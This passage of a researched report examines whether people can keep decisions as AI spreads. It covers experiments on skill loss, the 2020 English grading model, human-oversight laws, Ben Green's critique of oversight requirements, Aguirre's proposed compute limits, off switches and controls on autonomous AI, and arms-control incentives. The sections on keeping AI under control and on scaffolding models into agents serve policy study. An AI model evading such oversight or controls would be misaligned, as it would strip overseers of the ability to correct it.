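Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. In their second experiment, adults worked through fraction problems with or without AI and then tried three more alone. Those who had used AI got 71% right, against 77% for the others. Most of the harm was among people who had mainly asked for answers. They got 65%, while those who had asked for hints got 76%. Fifteen minutes is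 too short a time to forget how to do fractions, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the AI users were probably making less effort rather than losing ability.

Other experiments have found gains in learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in the same amount of time, with or without AI. On a test taken without AI right afterward, students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

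*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on new questions written to match the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. An hour with an AI tutor raised scores by about six points more than an hour of unrelated videos, and the gains were statistically equivalent to those from a human tutor. This shows that AI can teach well when it is used as a tutor. It is weaker evidence about whether employees learn from AI, because they usually ask for help to get the work finished.

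The results also depend on whether the test allows AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students. AI had a large positive effect (0.76 standard deviations) when students could still use it in the exam, but an effect indistinguishable from zero (−0.06) when they couldn't. A university that tested students only with AI available could therefore mistake dependence on AI for learning.

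The evidence is also mixed on Krakauer's claim that people with less skill are at greater risk. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found modest gains among less educated adults after they lost access to AI, and no harm to either the less or the more educated group, though it tested them immediately after the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one of the longer follow-ups, a surprise test after 45 days. Students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 points lower than those who had studied without one. None of these experiments followed people through years of reliance, so they provide little evidence on whether a professional could regain a lost skill.

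### Staff, procedures and records

An organization can lose the capacity to decide even if its employees keep their skills, because it also needs enough staff, procedures for reaching decisions, and access to the necessary information. It can lose all three through what Winner calls the technological imperative, the pressure to rearrange everything around a system to suit that system.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators could do this because they still had manual controls and knew how to use them. Commonwealth Bank could similarly reverse its call center job cuts within weeks, but if it had discovered its mistake two years later, it would have had to recruit and train new people.

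A whole population can also become locked into relying on a tool. Krakauer assumes that a tool with few users is less reliable, which gives people a reason to keep their own skills. As more people adopt the tool, it becomes more reliable and fewer people learn the skill it replaces. Nearly everyone may then depend on it, even if most would have preferred a society in which the skill was common.

In 2020, England set school grades with a statistical model, though not modern AI, and then went back to teachers' decisions. The government had canceled exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected these grades to be too generous and adjusted them with a model that relied heavily on each school's past results. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that students received on August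 13. Students protested, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual restored the teachers' grades, except where the model's grade was higher.

An instrumentalist would expect people to be able to take authority back when they want it, and here it took four days. But this was an easy case, because the teachers' grades were already on file and nobody had come to depend on a model used for one summer. Even so, the reversal caused problems. The share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly four in ten, and universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for. If the model had been setting grades for ten years and teachers had stopped assessing their students, the government could still have withdrawn it in four days, but it would have had no teachers' grades to use instead.

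An organization needs far fewer people to preserve a skill than to be able to take back every decision. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, a person needs an hour to decide one, and each employee works 150 hours a month. If staff decide a random 5% without seeing the AI's recommendation, three or four people stay in practice, and the lender can compare their decisions with the AI's. Taking back every decision would require about 67 people. The lender would have to find the other 63, but the staff who had stayed in practice could train them.

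## Whether law can keep decisions with people

A lender that has staff decide 5% of its applications without AI is paying to maintain a skill it may never need, and a competitor can save money by not doing so. A legislature could require every lender to do it. Most legislatures only require that a person be involved in each decision, which doesn't ensure that the person is able to make it well. Other proposals would restrict the AI systems themselves. Neither kind of law can bind rival countries, which would have to reach agreements with each other.

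### Laws that put a person in the decision

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which the court applied to SCHUFA, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, a contract makes the automation necessary, or a law authorizes it. Even then, the organization needs safeguards, which may include letting the person ask for a human to step in.

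The word "solely" is the weak point, because a company could try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". The SCHUFA judgment partly prevents this by treating a score as the decision when banks nearly always follow it. The UK, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, now uses the test of whether human involvement was "meaningful". Under the new wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *article 22a*, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

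Courts can examine whether a person meaningfully reviewed an automated decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The drivers had to sue to get this finding, and most people who lose a job or are refused a loan this way probably don't sue.

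The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and scoring credit. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Developers must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

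These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The official reason for the delay was to give regulators time to finish the technical standards and guidelines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. Because of the delay, there is no record of compliance with Article 14 to examine.

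California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars insurers from denying, delaying or changing care based solely on an algorithm. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must review each case and decide whether the care is medically necessary, as Brown and Grimm (2025) explain in *Healthcare AI 2025*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024 and it took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It would not settle the UnitedHealth dispute, because Medicare Advantage plans mostly fall under federal rules.

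But California already required a licensed professional to make such refusals before SB 1120. If the California lawsuit over Cigna's batch denials is right, which Cigna disputes, doctors formally made every one of those decisions. Signing one denial per second would presumably break the new law's requirement to review the case, but a regulator could prove it only with records of how long each review took. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) gives insurers guidance on the law. There seem to be no published figures on how much time reviewers now spend or how often they disagree with the software.

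### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that laws requiring human oversight of them can make matters worse. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

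Green found little evidence that people can do what these documents ask of them. They often accept bad advice and override good advice, and telling them to check more carefully doesn't fix this. Police in London who used live facial recognition overestimated the accuracy of its matches roughly threefold. But an evaluation of a tool for screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff caught many of the tool's errors. Green also counts most overrides of risk scores by American judges as harmful. That is fair for Kentucky, but less so for Virginia, where judges who were lenient with young defendants had a reason that wasn't factored into the score.

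His more original argument is that when everyone assumes somebody is checking, an agency can adopt a poor system without much opposition, and the employee who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame when the system fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief said the technology hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but the chief and the companies that supplied the software had chosen to rely on it.

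Courts have made the same assumption. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court has to ask whether it is good enough to change one.

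He would make agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the software is, as he thinks is true of police facial recognition. It would then ask how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software should make most or all of the decisions if they need little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, and people should decide without it if they need a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the software helps them. Those tests would start with ordinary people in a laboratory and then involve the staff who would use the system.

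The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of Green's models for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that since 2018 has required city departments to get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology.

This proposal might have stopped Robodebt, because officials would have had trouble leaving their lawyers' warnings out of a published justification. But city councilors reading a long technical report that an agency wrote with its supplier are in much the same position as a bank employee looking at a credit score. The proposal also covers only government agencies. It tries to keep people in charge of when software decides, rather than keep every decision with a person, and for simple decisions it would sometimes remove the human reviewer.

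### Limits on what companies may build

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants the law to restrict advanced AI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the technology's risks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties can still be a tool. AlphaGo is superhuman but does one thing, a self-driving car acts alone but only drives, and a passive oracle could be both general and very capable. He would require more of developers as their systems come closer to having all three properties. Several of the requirements involve a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

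| | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak in all three** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Strong in one** | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| **Strong in two** | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| **Strong in all three** | Approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
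| **Over a computing limit** | Prohibited | Prohibited |

So the full combination would need advance approval, and only systems above the computing limits would be illegal outright. Those limits are 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, mostly in training, and 10^20 operations a second when the system runs. No developer had trained a model that large when he wrote. The total includes the computing behind any other AI that helped produce the training data, so a company couldn't get around the limit by training a small model on a huge model's answers.

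Aguirre chose computing power because governments can measure it. One company, ASML, makes the machines that produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. Manufacturers could build in controls, such as a license that expires unless a regulator renews it. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away.

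For systems below the limits, he relies heavily on liability. The companies responsible for a system that is strong in all three respects would have to pay for the harm it did even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. If a company showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, the ordinary rules would apply, and it would usually pay only if it was at fault. This would give developers a financial reason to build tools.

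The limits would not stay effective for long without changes. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If training efficiency for the most capable AI improved at that rate, a system that took 10^27 operations to train would need only about 10^25 five years later, the level at which his rules would only start to require reporting. He accepts that governments would have to keep lowering the limits or replace them with rules about what systems can do.

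The scaffold is a harder problem, because turning a predictor into an agent takes ordinary code and almost no training. The limit on speed would restrict how fast the agent could run, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building it. Aguirre partly anticipates this by defining a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out tasks with many steps, and as passive only if it would still be very limited after modest changes.

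This test may permit very few general, capable systems. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, yet within weeks of its release in 2023 programmers had written scaffolds, such as AutoGPT, that made it pursue goals in a loop. The scaffolds worked badly, but mostly because the model wasn't good enough, and today's models are much better. LawZero's Predictor might not qualify as passive either, since its designers say that people can make it part of an agent. In a note, Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, but many people want an adviser for help with those things.

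Liability would still help here, because it would also fall on whoever added the scaffold. A company that runs its own model can watch for customers who add one and cut them off, but a company that has published its model can't.

SCHUFA's formula would presumably be in the top row of the table, which sets no requirements, although in practice its scores determined decisions. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves, and he says existing law should deal with the automation of judicial and life-and-death decisions. But his own enforcement measures deal mainly with which systems exist, so they would need to be combined with rules on use that work better than the present ones.

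### Agreements between rivals

A government can make all its companies stop at once, which removes much of the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. But it can't stop another country's companies or army. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, then sign an agreement that lets each check on the other.

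Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to keep their weapons under human control. In the table, the first number is the payoff to the country choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival is restrained | Rival is unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Unrestrained** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is restrained, a country gets 4 instead of 3 by giving up restraint. If its rival is unrestrained, the country gets 2 instead of 1. Both countries therefore give up restraint and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get by staying restrained together.

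An agreement can change this if breaking it is costly. Restraint becomes the better choice when

chance of detection × penalty > 1.

If a country has a 90% chance of getting caught, a penalty slightly above 1.1 is enough. At 20% the penalty must exceed 5, and at 5% it must exceed 20.

Large penalties are hard to arrange between great powers, because nobody can fine them. Often the only penalty is that the other side gives up restraint too, which reduces the violator's payoff from 3 points a year to 2. If violations have a 20% chance of being detected, the other side would have to stay unrestrained for more than five years to deter a single violation, and the violator would have to care about losses that far ahead. With a 90% chance, two years would be enough. Countries therefore find restraint easier where they can see violations.

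Arms control has tended to work better where countries could detect violations. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where others could detect a test from far away. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which a country can make in ordinary-looking laboratories, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing.

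In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, so by the calculation above it should be worthless, but the payoffs in the table leave out accidents. If automating the launch decision added a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and such a war meant a loss of 10,000 points, the expected loss would be 10 points. That is far more than the single point a country could gain by automating, so the country would keep people in charge whatever its rival did.

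The Lima statement is therefore easy to keep, but it is also weak evidence that the two countries would accept limits on something they wanted. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president could still learn of incoming missiles from software, and with a few minutes to respond, he would depend on it much as the Patriot crews depended on theirs.

Armies have more to gain from autonomous weapons. Governments have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, but they didn't commit to a treaty.

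*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the weapons convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, but the convention works by consensus, so 98 states can't outvote a few that object.

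Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify if it only required human control. A Patriot battery looks much the same from outside in automatic and semi-automatic mode, and an army could change the setting on its drones after inspectors left. Limits on where weapons that fire by themselves may operate, or a ban on using them against people, would be easier to verify because violations would leave wreckage, witnesses and video. A treaty on such weapons also wouldn't cover Maven, since officers approve its targets.

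Violations of computing limits are easier to detect, at least for now, because large data centers need so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and few factories can make the chips. But if training the same system takes less computing each year, a violator will eventually need only a small data center. Detection would then become less likely, and the penalty would have to rise to compensate.

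The same calculation applies to a company deciding whether to obey a law like SB 1120. Suppose an insurer saves $2 million a year by letting doctors sign refusals unread, and a regulator has a 2% chance of finding out each year. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the insurer. The law could instead require the insurer to record how long each doctor had the file open, and to mix in some old cases in which the software was known to be wrong. If that raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough, provided the records weren't falsified.
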